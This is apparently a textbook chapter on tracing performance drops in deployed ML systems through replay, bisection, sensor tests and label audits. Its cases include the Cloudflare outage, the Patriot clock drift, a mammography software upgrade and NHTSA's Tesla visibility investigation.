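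The investigator then runs the reference set through the live system and compares each answer and score with those saved from an earlier run. The comparison requires no labels. Running the set twice beforehand shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. For many models, they do not vary at all. A difference larger than this normal variation means that something has changed. Scores are more sensitive than answers, because a faulty scaling program may lower a score from 0.97 to 0.92 without changing the recognized character.

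If the outputs have not changed, the steps from the point where the test pictures enter to the final output still treat those pictures as before. This does not rule out a change in the camera or its internal software, which need their own test, or in how the system handles kinds of pictures missing from the test.

### The two-by-two replay

Replay means running recorded inputs through a chosen version of the system. In a two-by-two replay, the investigator runs one version from before the change point and one from after it on pictures from both periods. The same people should label all the pictures by the same method. If the car park's error rate has risen from 1 to 3 percent, there are four simple patterns of results.

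| Old version, old pictures | New version, old pictures | Old version, new pictures | New version, new pictures | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% | The software, settings or model |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | The steps before storage, the cars or the labels |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | A combination of new version and new pictures |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Something in live operation that the replay leaves out, or the original measurement |

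In the top row, the errors depend on which version is running. A new scaling program that blurs every picture will cause errors on last month's pictures as well as this month's, and restoring the old program should remove the errors.

In the row below, both versions read last month's plates well and this month's badly, so the difference between the versions is not the cause. The cause is either earlier in the chain, such as dirt on the lens or a new plate series, or a change in the labels.

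In the third pattern, the system fails only when two changes combine. Suppose a new cropping program cuts off anything after the seventh character. This does no harm until the licensing authority issues plates with eight, which the old program would have read. The new program still reads the older plates, so a clean result on a reference set of old pictures can't replace the full replay.

In the bottom row, the replay did not reproduce the problem. The live system may have been overloaded, or the replay may have used different settings. It is also worth rechecking that performance really fell.

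The results often don't single out one change. Rates of 1, 2, 2 and 3 percent would mean that the new version and the new pictures each add one percentage point. If all four rates are 3 percent, the fault probably began before the supposed change point.

Two of the four runs, the old version on old pictures and the new version on new pictures, should give the same answer for each picture as the live system recorded. The investigator should check this before looking at the other two runs. If any answers differ, the replay does not match the live system, and the investigator should first find out why.

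Running both versions on the same pictures also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 2,000 pictures, both versions misread 15, only the old version misreads 5 and only the new version misreads 45. The 15 shared errors count equally against both versions, so the comparison depends on the other 50. If the versions were equally good, the new version would make about 25 of those errors, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its actual count of 45 is 5.7 standard deviations higher.

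### Bisection

If the errors follow the version, the next task is to find the release that introduced them. Suppose staff made 64 releases after the last version known to be good, and the 64th is bad. Testing them in order could take 63 tests. Bisection starts with the 32nd. If it is bad, one of the first 32 releases introduced the fault, and if it is good, one of the last 32 did. Each test halves the number of candidates, so n releases need about log₂ n tests, which is six for 64 releases and ten for 1,000.

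The 45 pictures that only the new version misreads make a good test set, because a version should misread most of them if it has the fault and read most of them correctly if it doesn't.

Bisection assumes that the fault is present in every release after the one that introduced it, and that each test correctly identifies whether a release is faulty. An intermittent fault breaks the second assumption. If a bad version fails in only half of its runs, a single run will miss the fault half the time and send the search into the wrong half of the list. Testing the version five times reduces the chance of missing the fault to 1 in 32.

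When it takes two changes to cause a failure, bisection finds only the later one, because the system works until that change is made. The earlier change may deserve as much attention. This is one reason to separate the trigger of a failure from its underlying cause, as Google does in its figures. New configurations triggered 31 percent of the outages, but in a separate list of root causes, software accounts for 41 percent and failures in the development process for 20 percent.

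### A file that grew too large

Cloudflare's network carries traffic to its customers' websites. One of its models scores each request, and customers use the scores to block bots (automated visitors). The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses, and a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. A small change upstream made this system fail in the outage of 18 November (Cloudflare, 2025).

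At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query asked for the columns of a certain table but did not specify which database to search. Until then it had found one set of columns. With the new permissions it also found the underlying copy of the same table, and it put duplicate features into the file. The program that loads the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use, and the new file exceeded the limit. (A plain doubling of 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference.)

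The effect depended on the version of the proxy, the program that passes requests on. The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. An operator who watched only for error messages would have missed the older version's failure.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, 23 minutes after the change. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. This looked more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at about the same time, which strengthened the suspicion of an attack.

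At 13:05 the team moved two affected services to an earlier version of the proxy, and the errors decreased. The earlier version had the same problem with milder effects, so the improvement did not prove that the new proxy was at fault. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and tested an old one, and the service recovered. This was much better evidence, because the test replaced the suspect file itself. They sent the old file to the whole network by 14:30, and the remaining services were back to normal at 17:06.

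Bisecting all the logged changes would have led to the trigger, which was the new permissions. A list limited to new versions of the model would have missed it. But the query already lacked a database name before that day, and the newer proxy already contained the code that crashed on an oversized file.

### Services that change without notice

Many operators rent a model from a cloud provider, sending it pictures and receiving answers over an API, a connection between programs. They can't freeze the model's version or see the provider's list of changes, so they rely mainly on the reference set to detect a change.

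For *How Did the Model Change?* (2022), Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the same datasets through commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in 2020 and again in 2021. They found significant changes in 12 of 36 cases, and on several datasets the predictions had become significantly worse. Because the inputs were the same in both years, a change in the world can't explain the difference.

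Overall accuracy can hide such changes, so the researchers also recommended tracking the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the service gives each answer for each true class. Providers charge for each request, so the researchers designed a method that chooses which kinds of inputs to test next. It needed up to 90 percent fewer requests than random sampling.

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is an archive of 1,761,417 inputs to commercial services, with the services' answers and confidence scores from 2020 to 2022. It covers tasks such as image tagging and speech recognition. After a provider withdraws an old version, investigators can use saved answers like these instead of rerunning it on the same inputs.

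But the operator can't run a withdrawn model on new pictures, so one of the four replay results is missing. If the current service still does well on the old pictures and badly on the new ones, the operator can't tell whether the change in the pictures caused the failure by itself or only in combination with the new model. Only the provider could find out, if it has kept the old version.

### Tracing a shift through the components

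In a system with dozens of programs, it may not be obvious which part to replay. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a map with arrows from causes to effects. Its data variables are the outputs of each processing step. Its modulators are settings or conditions that affect a step, such as the model version or the age of the data. Its random variables stand for things in the world that the system observes only through recordings.

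Each variable depends on its direct causes through what the paper calls a mechanism:

P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)

Here Xⱼ is the variable and PAⱼ are its direct causes. If a variable shifts but its mechanism stays the same, the shift came from a change in its causes. At the car park, the brightness of the cropped plates depends on the brightness of the camera's pictures. If both have become darker and the relationship between them is unchanged, the cropping program is not responsible. If only the crops have become darker, the program is the most likely cause.

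The investigator starts with a broad view of the map to find which subsystem changed, and so which team to call. A detailed view of that subsystem then shows which component changed. If the shift was already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, a view of the environment helps to test whether a known outside event explains it.

Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a company that predicts which customers will leave and chooses promotions to keep them. When the ranking of the promotions shifts, an analyst using the broad view traces the change to the customer activity figures, and may then use the detailed view to trace those figures to errors in reading the raw activity logs. If the logs are sound, a fall in service quality might explain why customers are less active. If no known event fits, the cause remains undetermined and may still be internal.

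The proposal works with various methods of calculating each part's share of a shift, including Shapley values. The paper offers a worked illustration and a research agenda, but doesn't test the proposal in a running system. The reasoning depends on a correct map, and the people who draw it may leave out the dependency that failed, as Cloudflare's engineers might have done with the database permissions. The map must also include true classes if it is to be used to explain a rise in errors, because a shift can be harmless.

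### Where replay misleads

Replay tests only the steps after the point where the system stored its inputs, so it can miss a change made earlier. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models on older intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict deaths and long stays, then tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital had switched to a new record system, which used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for instance, went from code 211 to code 220045. A model that relied on the old code received no heart rate data, even though nurses were still measuring heart rates.

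The researchers measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a random forest, one type of model, this probability dropped by 0.29, but by only 0.06 when they grouped the codes by clinical meaning before training. The patients were the same in both tests, so most of the loss came from how the records represented them. Changes in patients or treatment may account for some of the rest.

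A replay of the stored tables would have given the second pattern, with errors that follow the inputs, and could have led an investigator to look for a change in the patients. The same could happen at a car park that stores only the cropped pictures of plates. If a new cropping program blurs the pictures before they are stored, every version of the model will read them less accurately. Operators can avoid this by storing the camera's original files and, for a small sample of cars, the output of each later step.

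Unlogged settings are another source of error. Suppose an attendant raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 on a settings screen, and the replay uses today's value for both versions. Both will then call the attendant too often and appear equally at fault. Comparing their answers with the recorded ones exposes the mistake, because the old version no longer reproduces its own decisions. Such gaps in the records seem to be common. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that existing tools rarely connect the signals from a running system with the history of its data and model versions.

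Faulty hardware can have the same effect as an unlogged setting. Chen, Yan and colleagues mention faulty graphics processors that made models produce gibberish. A replay on a computer without the fault would give correct answers in all four runs.

Timing is harder to reproduce, because a replay usually sends one picture at a time to an idle machine, while the live system may have had to handle fifty at once. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a speech service whose output was occasionally malformed under heavy load. Some inputs also change with time. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, in its summary of a data-validation system at Google, discusses values such as a running count of clicks, which have changed when a program looks them up later. At the car park, replaying last month's arrivals against today's permit list would reject drivers whose permits have since expired.

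The investigator can reduce these problems by using the values the system looked up at the time and sending the pictures in their original order and at their original pace. If the fault still does not appear, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side on the same arriving cars, with only one connected to the barrier.

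## Testing whether the sensor changed

When a replay shows that the errors depend on the pictures and not the software, the cars or the camera may have changed. The camera is usually easier to check, because the investigator can point it at an object that stays the same.

### How sensors change

The table lists the usual reasons why a sensor begins to record the same scene differently.

| Cause | Typical course | Trace in the recordings |
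|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Gradual, over months or years | Darker or noisier pictures, dead pixels in fixed positions |
| Dirt | Gradual, or sudden after a splash | A dull or blurred patch that stays in one part of the frame until someone cleans the lens |
| Misalignment | Usually sudden, after a knock | Fixed objects, such as a kerb, appear in a new position |
| Clock error | Gradual, until a restart | Times that differ more and more from those of other devices |
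| Replacement | Sudden | A new serial number, with slightly different brightness, colour or field of view |
| New firmware | Sudden | A new version number, with different contrast, noise or sharpness |

Firmware is the software stored inside the camera. A firmware update is easy to miss because the camera looks the same and keeps its serial number, and the supplier may have installed the update remotely without telling the operator. Replacing a broken camera with another of the same model can also change the firmware, since the new unit often comes with a newer version.

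A sensor update can cause recognition failures even when it makes the pictures clearer to a person, because the new pictures may look less like the ones the model learned from.

### How slow drift uses up a margin

The dirty lens at the car park showed that a steady cause can produce a sudden failure. How sudden it is depends on how much the scores vary from car to car. Suppose the average score starts at 0.95, the threshold is 0.90, and a fading infrared lamp lowers every score by 0.001 a day. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005, the barrier refuses about 2 percent of cars on day 40, half of them on day 50 and 98 percent on day 60. With a standard deviation of 0.02, refusals reach 2 percent on day 10 but don't reach 98 percent until day 90.

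Suppose the average score starts M above the threshold and falls by r each day. The system then refuses half the cars after M/r days. If the scores have standard deviation σ, the share of cars refused rises from 2 to 98 percent in about 4σ/r days. A system that reads all its plates about equally well has a small σ, so it gives the least warning.

The average score dates this failure better than the refusals do, because it falls by the same amount every day from the start. An investigator who goes by the refusals will search the log around day 40 and find nothing, because the lamp had already been fading for weeks. A steady decline in the score before a failure suggests drift, while a flat score followed by a sudden change suggests a replacement, a knock or an update.

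### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

When the Patriot's radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. It treats an object that appears inside the gate as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the prediction is far enough off, the missile passes outside the gate and the system ignores it.

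The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. In binary, one tenth has an endless string of digits, like one third in decimal notation, and the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only some of them. The GAO's figures match what happens if the computer keeps 23 binary digits after the point and drops the rest. One tenth then becomes

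838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.099999905

which is too small by about 0.000000095. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so by then the calculated time is about 0.34 seconds behind. The table gives the GAO's figures.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
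| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The error grew steadily, but tracking failed only once the error was large enough. Data from Israel showed a shift of 20 percent of the range gate after 8 hours, and Army officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the shift is proportional to time, the Patriot would reach that limit after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

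The shifts in the GAO's table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At the lower speed the gate would have shifted by about 575 metres, which is still far too much. The GAO also does not explain why the timing error failed to cancel out. The prediction depends on the time since the last detection, which would be almost right if the start and end times were both too small by nearly the same amount. Presumably the computer converted some times more accurately than others.

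The GAO calls this a software problem, and the faulty calculation was made in the weapons-control computer, so strictly the fault belongs to the data path. But it behaved like sensor drift, because it got worse without anyone changing anything. Comparing program versions would not have revealed it. A replay on a freshly started computer could also have missed it, because the clock would have been close to zero. The useful test is to plot the error against the hours since the last restart.

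American commanders had no data for such a plot. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and the commanders decided against external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and their data reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it failed. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours or more at a time. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft much slower than a Scud.

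On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds, and doing so every few hours would have reset the clock to zero and prevented large shifts. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### Tests on the device

An operator can mount a board with black, white and grey patches and a few sharply printed characters in the camera's view, and photograph it every night at the same hour with the same lamp. Since the scene is fixed, a change in the brightness of the patches, the width of the edges or the position of the board in the image points to the camera, its mounting or the lamp. The board itself can fade or collect dirt, so the investigator can rule out most other explanations by cleaning it and comparing it with a spare kept indoors.

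A fixed target can also miss a real change. Many cameras adjust exposure and sharpening to the content of each picture, so new firmware may change images of a moving car without changing images of a still board. The target also needs to test the image features the model relies on. A standard that ensures pictures look good to people may allow a change in fine texture that alters a model's scores.

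Another test is to have two cameras photograph the same cars. Suppose the average brightness of a plate varies from car to car with a standard deviation of 20 units, but the difference between the two cameras' pictures of the same plate has a standard deviation of only 2. With 100 cars, the average brightness from one camera is uncertain by about 2 units, and the average difference between the cameras by about 0.2. A one-unit shift in one camera would be too small to detect from its pictures alone, but easy to detect by comparing the two cameras.

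The comparison shows that one of the cameras changed but not which one, so the investigator needs a third camera or a fixed target to tell. The comparison fails if both cameras change in the same way, for example because the supplier updated them on the same night or dust settled on both lenses. The same fault is less likely to affect a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as radar, which doesn't need light.

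If the car park has two entrances and only one has errors, the investigator can swap the cameras.

| Result of the swap | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The errors move with the camera | The camera or the settings stored in it |
| The errors stay at the same entrance | The light, the cars, the mounting, the cable or the computer there |
| The errors disappear | A loose plug, a wrong angle or a clock that the swap itself put right |
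| Both entrances now have errors | A second fault, or damage during the swap |

The third result can easily mislead. Unplugging a Patriot computer to test it elsewhere would have reset its clock and made the fault disappear for several hours. Swapping the cameras back and waiting at least as long as the fault originally took to appear gives a more reliable answer.

With many cameras, starting with the records is often quicker. Picture files usually have a header, a block of text that gives the device, its firmware version and the time. The investigator can use it to calculate the error rate for each device and each version. But the versions may be running under different conditions. Suppose that every camera in a covered entrance misreads 1 percent of plates and every outdoor camera misreads 5 percent, whatever its firmware. If the new firmware handled 9,000 outdoor readings and 1,000 covered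 ones, its error rate is 4.6 percent. If the old firmware handled the opposite mix, its rate is 1.4 percent. The new firmware seems more than three times as bad, although it has no effect. The investigator can avoid this mistake by comparing each camera's error rate before and after its own update.

### An update to the mammography machines

Researchers in Scotland found such a change in a breast-screening service. They tested Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. The images came from five machines of the same make and model, with no known differences at the start of the study. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends calling the woman back for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The test was retrospective, so Mia's results did not affect anyone's care.

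At the preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have called back 47.7 percent of the women, while the service had called back 5.0 percent. Mia's developers had not evaluated the program on this model of machine before, so a threshold that didn't suit the new pictures may have been why. The company that makes Mia received 16,204 examinations for calibration and calculated a new threshold of 0.2938.

The new threshold revealed a second problem. When the researchers plotted each machine's monthly call-back rate, they found a sudden rise on four machines, each on a different date. The image headers showed that each rise coincided with the machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not receive the upgrade during the study.

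| | Software version 1.7 | Software version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly call-back rate | 8.3 to 13.2% | 23.8 to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly call-back rate | 3.8 to 6.9% | 2.5 to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Share of women without cancer whom the first reader correctly cleared | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Chance variation between months is far too small to explain the gap. Even the lowest monthly rate after the upgrade (79 of 332 women) exceeds the highest before it (183 of 1,382) by about four standard errors.

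The researchers could also rule out other causes. Mia stayed at the same version throughout, so the model had not changed. A sudden increase in cancers or in hard-to-read cases should also have changed the first reader's call-back rate, but it stayed about the same. A change in the labels could not have caused the jump either, because the program's call-back rate depends only on its decisions, not on the true classes.

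The evidence that the upgrade did not affect human readers is strong for women without cancer, because 10,190 of them had examinations after it. The evidence is weaker for women with cancer, because only 66 of the cancers came after the upgrade. The figures are still compatible with a fall of about six percentage points in the reader's sensitivity.

### Why different upgrade dates help

The machines received the upgrade on different dates, so each served as a comparison for the others. If they had all received it on the same day, its effect would have been hard to separate from that of anything else that happened that day, such as a new invitation policy or a change in how the service stored its pictures. The staggered upgrades were a natural experiment, meaning that nobody planned them as a test but they happened much as a researcher might have arranged them.

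Suppose machine A receives the upgrade in March and machine B in July. Between February and April, the call-back rate rises from 11 to 30 percent on A and from 11 to 12 percent on B. Because B has not yet been upgraded, its rise of 1 percentage point is an estimate of how much A's rate would have risen without the upgrade. Subtracting that from A's rise of 19 points leaves about 18 points due to the upgrade. Statisticians call this method difference in differences. If B's rate makes the same jump after its upgrade in July while A's stays level, the result no longer depends on one pair of months.

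A rough calculation shows that coincidence is unlikely. Over 36 months, each machine has 35 month-to-month changes. If each machine's largest rise were equally likely to be any of these changes, independently of the other machines, the chance that all four rises would coincide with their machines' upgrades would be 1 in 35⁴, or about 1 in 1.5 million.

The calculation cannot separate the effect of new software from that of other work an engineer may do on the same day, such as recalibrating the detector or replacing a part. The order of upgrades can also mislead if the service upgrades the machines with the worst images first. If a machine keeps the raw measurements from its detector, the investigator can process the same exposures with the old and the new software and compare the model's scores. Because the exposures are the same, neither differences between patients nor the engineer's other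 work can affect the comparison. The Scottish researchers noted that the update included several enhancements that may have altered the images, but did not identify which one mattered.

To correct for this, they used a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the 45,444 examinations that the company had not used for calibration, this lowered the call-back rate from 48.3 percent at the original threshold to 13.0 percent. Mia would have called back about 16,000 fewer women, but it would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers instead of 298. The first reader had flagged 261, with a call-back rate of 5.4 percent.

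Separate thresholds work if the upgrade raised the scores but women with cancer still mostly scored higher than women without it. If the new software had blurred out small tumours, no threshold could have recovered them. This was hard to check because there were few cancers after the upgrade, and the researchers had to give the company 35 more cancer cases from one upgraded machine to set the second threshold. A threshold set for one version also becomes useless at the next upgrade, so the service has to know about each upgrade in advance.

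### When drift follows the order of measurement

The dates of the Scottish upgrades helped because they were not tied to the patients. In gas sensor experiments, the date of a recording can be tied to the gas being measured. A metal-oxide gas sensor contains a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts on its surface. The film ages and collects contaminants, so the same gas may give a different reading a year later. Researchers have published recordings that span several years to help others correct for this drift.

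Suppose a laboratory records ethanol in January, ammonia in February and acetone in March, while the sensor's reading in clean air drifts from 100 units to 110 and then 120. A model can now name the gas from the clean-air reading, before any gas has arrived. It may appear almost perfect when tested on other recordings from the same months, but it will fail in April. The laboratory may then conclude that drift has ruined a good model, when the model had learned to recognize the month instead of the gas.

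Critics later found this flaw in a gas-sensor dataset that many studies had used as a benchmark. The gases had not been measured in random order, so a model could tell them apart by the sensor's drift. Subtracting the clean-air reading may not solve the problem, because the strength of the sensor's response can drift too. A simple check is to give the model only the part of each recording from before the gas arrives. It should then do no better than guessing. Measuring the gases in random order prevents the flaw, and measuring the same reference gas every day shows how the sensor is changing.

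The same precaution applies to tests at the car park. If an investigator photographs the test board with the old camera all morning and with the new one all afternoon, the change in daylight also affects the comparison. Alternating between the cameras every few minutes removes most of this effect.

### A damaged camera and a blinded one

A working camera can also record nothing useful. Low sun can fill the picture with white, and fog can hide a car from any camera. If the fog counts as part of the scene, X is unusual but P(X\*|X) is unchanged. A cracked lens or moisture inside the camera's housing changes P(X\*|X), because the same scene now gives a different picture.

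Glare and camera damage can look identical in a single picture, so the investigator needs other pictures for comparison. Glare returns at the same hours and from the same direction, affects neighbouring cameras that face the same way, and disappears when the sun moves. A damaged camera usually also performs poorly on a fixed target in good light, and the fault remains when the camera is moved. Moisture in the housing is harder to identify because it may clear as the camera warms, so a picture of the target taken at noon could look normal. The investigator should therefore photograph the target under the conditions in which the errors occurred.

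Damage and glare can also combine. A scratched lens may scatter low sunlight across the whole picture, even when a clean lens would work well. The errors then occur only at sunset and only on the scratched camera. Comparing that camera with an undamaged one beside it shows that the scratch and the low sun both contribute.

An operator can clean or replace a damaged camera. If the camera works but fog blocks its view, the system needs a different kind of sensor alongside it, or a way to detect that the view is blocked and hand over to a person in time.

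### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, relies on the last of these solutions. Its software uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

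The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this warning system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

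On the same day, the agency opened engineering analysis EA26002 with a second document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for analysis. The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly, which could occur even if every camera was working perfectly.

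Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after.

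According to NHTSA, Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed another improvement, "direct photon-counting", and that this eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If the claim is right, the update changes how the cameras record the same scene, so investigators need to know whether each car had it when it crashed.

The crash count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Uneven under-reporting can create a false trend in recorded crashes.

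NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks Tesla for many of the records needed for the tests above. For every relevant crash, it requests the FSD version, the firmware, whether the car had either of two named updates, the alerts and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would allow crash rates to be calculated. Tesla removed radar before that date, so the mileage can't show whether crashes became more frequent after the removal. The agency also requests Tesla's own test results from before and after the removal, and all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

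The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from correctly classifying objects or the road ahead. It notes that wipers can deal with some rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure adjustments with some light sources. This definition suits a safety investigation because the driver needs a warning whatever blocks the view. The definition alone does not distinguish a damaged camera from an undamaged one in fog, but the videos and logs that the agency requested for each crash may help.

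NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the alert that drivers get when the system recognizes poor visibility. In 2024 Tesla changed this "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers could react later as a result, even if the cameras and detection software worked as before. The agency also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards.

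Outsiders may see only part of the answers. During the first phase, Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of a submission permanently confidential, and crash reports also contain redactions. On 6 August 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about the software in each crash, the changes to the system and the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a safety recall, according to the news site Electrek (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as examining whether the system recognizes reduced visibility and warns drivers appropriately.

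## Testing whether the labels changed

If the software and the camera pass their tests, the labels may be at fault. Clerks who are careless or follow different instructions can make a reliable system look inaccurate, and their labels can harm the model if someone later retrains it on them.

### How label errors inflate the count

Suppose the car park has a second system, which classes each arriving vehicle as a car or a van. It gets a share e of the vehicles wrong, and the clerks mislabel a share q, independently of the system's errors. The answer and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

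measured error = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

If the system's true error rate is 2 percent and 1 percent of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 3.0 percent. If 8 percent of the labels are wrong, the measured rate more than triples to 9.7 percent, although the system still gets 2 vehicles in 100 wrong. For number plates, the measured rate with label errors at 8 percent would be 9.8 percent, because a misread plate almost never matches a mistyped one.

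An investigator who knows q can work backwards from the measured error m:

e = (m − q) / (1 − 2q)

The result depends heavily on q. If m is 9.7 percent and the investigator puts label errors at 7 percent instead of 8, the estimate of the true error rate is 3.1 percent instead of 2. The result also depends on whether the clerks and the system make their errors independently. A dark picture can mislead both, and if both give the same wrong answer, the comparison counts it as right. With a true error rate of 2 percent and label errors at 8 percent, the measured error could range from 6 percent (if the clerks mislabel every vehicle that the system gets wrong) to 10 percent (if they mislabel none of those).

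Label errors distort figures most for a rare class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and the system flags 90 of them and 5 percent of the healthy women. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong at random, 99 healthy women are recorded as having cancer, about as many as the real cases. The system correctly does not flag most of these healthy women, so its measured sensitivity falls from 90 percent to about 48 percent.

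If the measured error triples while the system's mix of answers and its scores stay the same, changed labels are a likely cause, although concept shift can produce the same pattern.

### Retraining on the changed labels

Suppose the clerks receive new instructions to type a zero for every letter O, and 5 percent of plates contain an O. The model misreads 1 percent of plates. The operator sees the measured error rise, retrains the model on recent labels and tests it again.

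| Model | Error against the true plates | Error against the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before the change | 1% | About 6% |
| Retrained on the new labels | About 6% | 1% |

The retrained system now turns away permit holders with an O on their plates, because the permit list still contains the letter. An operator who looks only at the last column will miss this and think that retraining fixed the problem. Testing both models on a reference set with labels from before the change reveals the mistake. Random typing errors usually do less harm in training than a consistent change like this one, because they do not all push the model towards the same wrong answer.

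### Why labels change

One person's accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes annotators who each sorted 200 small photographs for a research dataset. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much worse. Another was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, but still passed the built-in attention checks. The researchers chose these annotators because their accuracy drifted, so the examples do not show how common drift is.

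An annotator's standard can also change between batches. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether items from research papers were annoying. One of them applied the label to 5.6 percent of the items from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0 percent in the next, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch and the items came in random order, so a difference between the items is an unlikely cause. The researchers also hid 80 repeated items in the work, and this annotator changed two of them to "annoying" and none away from it. This is weak evidence either way, because a rise of 4.4 percentage points would change only three or four of the 80 labels.

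Changing the instructions to annotators can have a much larger effect. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare models. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation pictures and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. They first asked annotators to mark every object, but later limited this to objects that stand out at first sight, because the labels had come to depend on how hard each person looked. They found several valid classes in 33.3 percent of the pictures, while four earlier projects had reported between 11.0 and 21.6 percent. They attribute their higher figure to their initial, exhaustive approach.

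Pay, screening and the layout of the task can also affect workers' answers. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier project's question about ImageNet pictures. They paid about twice as much, accepted only workers with a good record and changed the mix of pictures on each screen. On average, 85 percent of workers confirmed a picture's official label, compared with 71 percent in the earlier project.

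Labels can also go missing, as with the crashes that Tesla could not uniformly identify. If clerks stop labelling the hardest cases, measured performance improves without any improvement in the system.

### Labels that copy the system

Many labelling tools show the model's answer to save time. Suppose the plate reader gets 2 percent of plates wrong, and a new screen fills in its reading for the clerk to confirm. If the clerks overlook half of the mistakes, the measured error falls to 1 percent. When a later update removes the suggestion, the measured error suddenly doubles to 2 percent, and the operator may look for a fault in the plate reader, which has not changed. Retraining on labels confirmed this way would also teach the model to repeat the misreadings the clerks missed.

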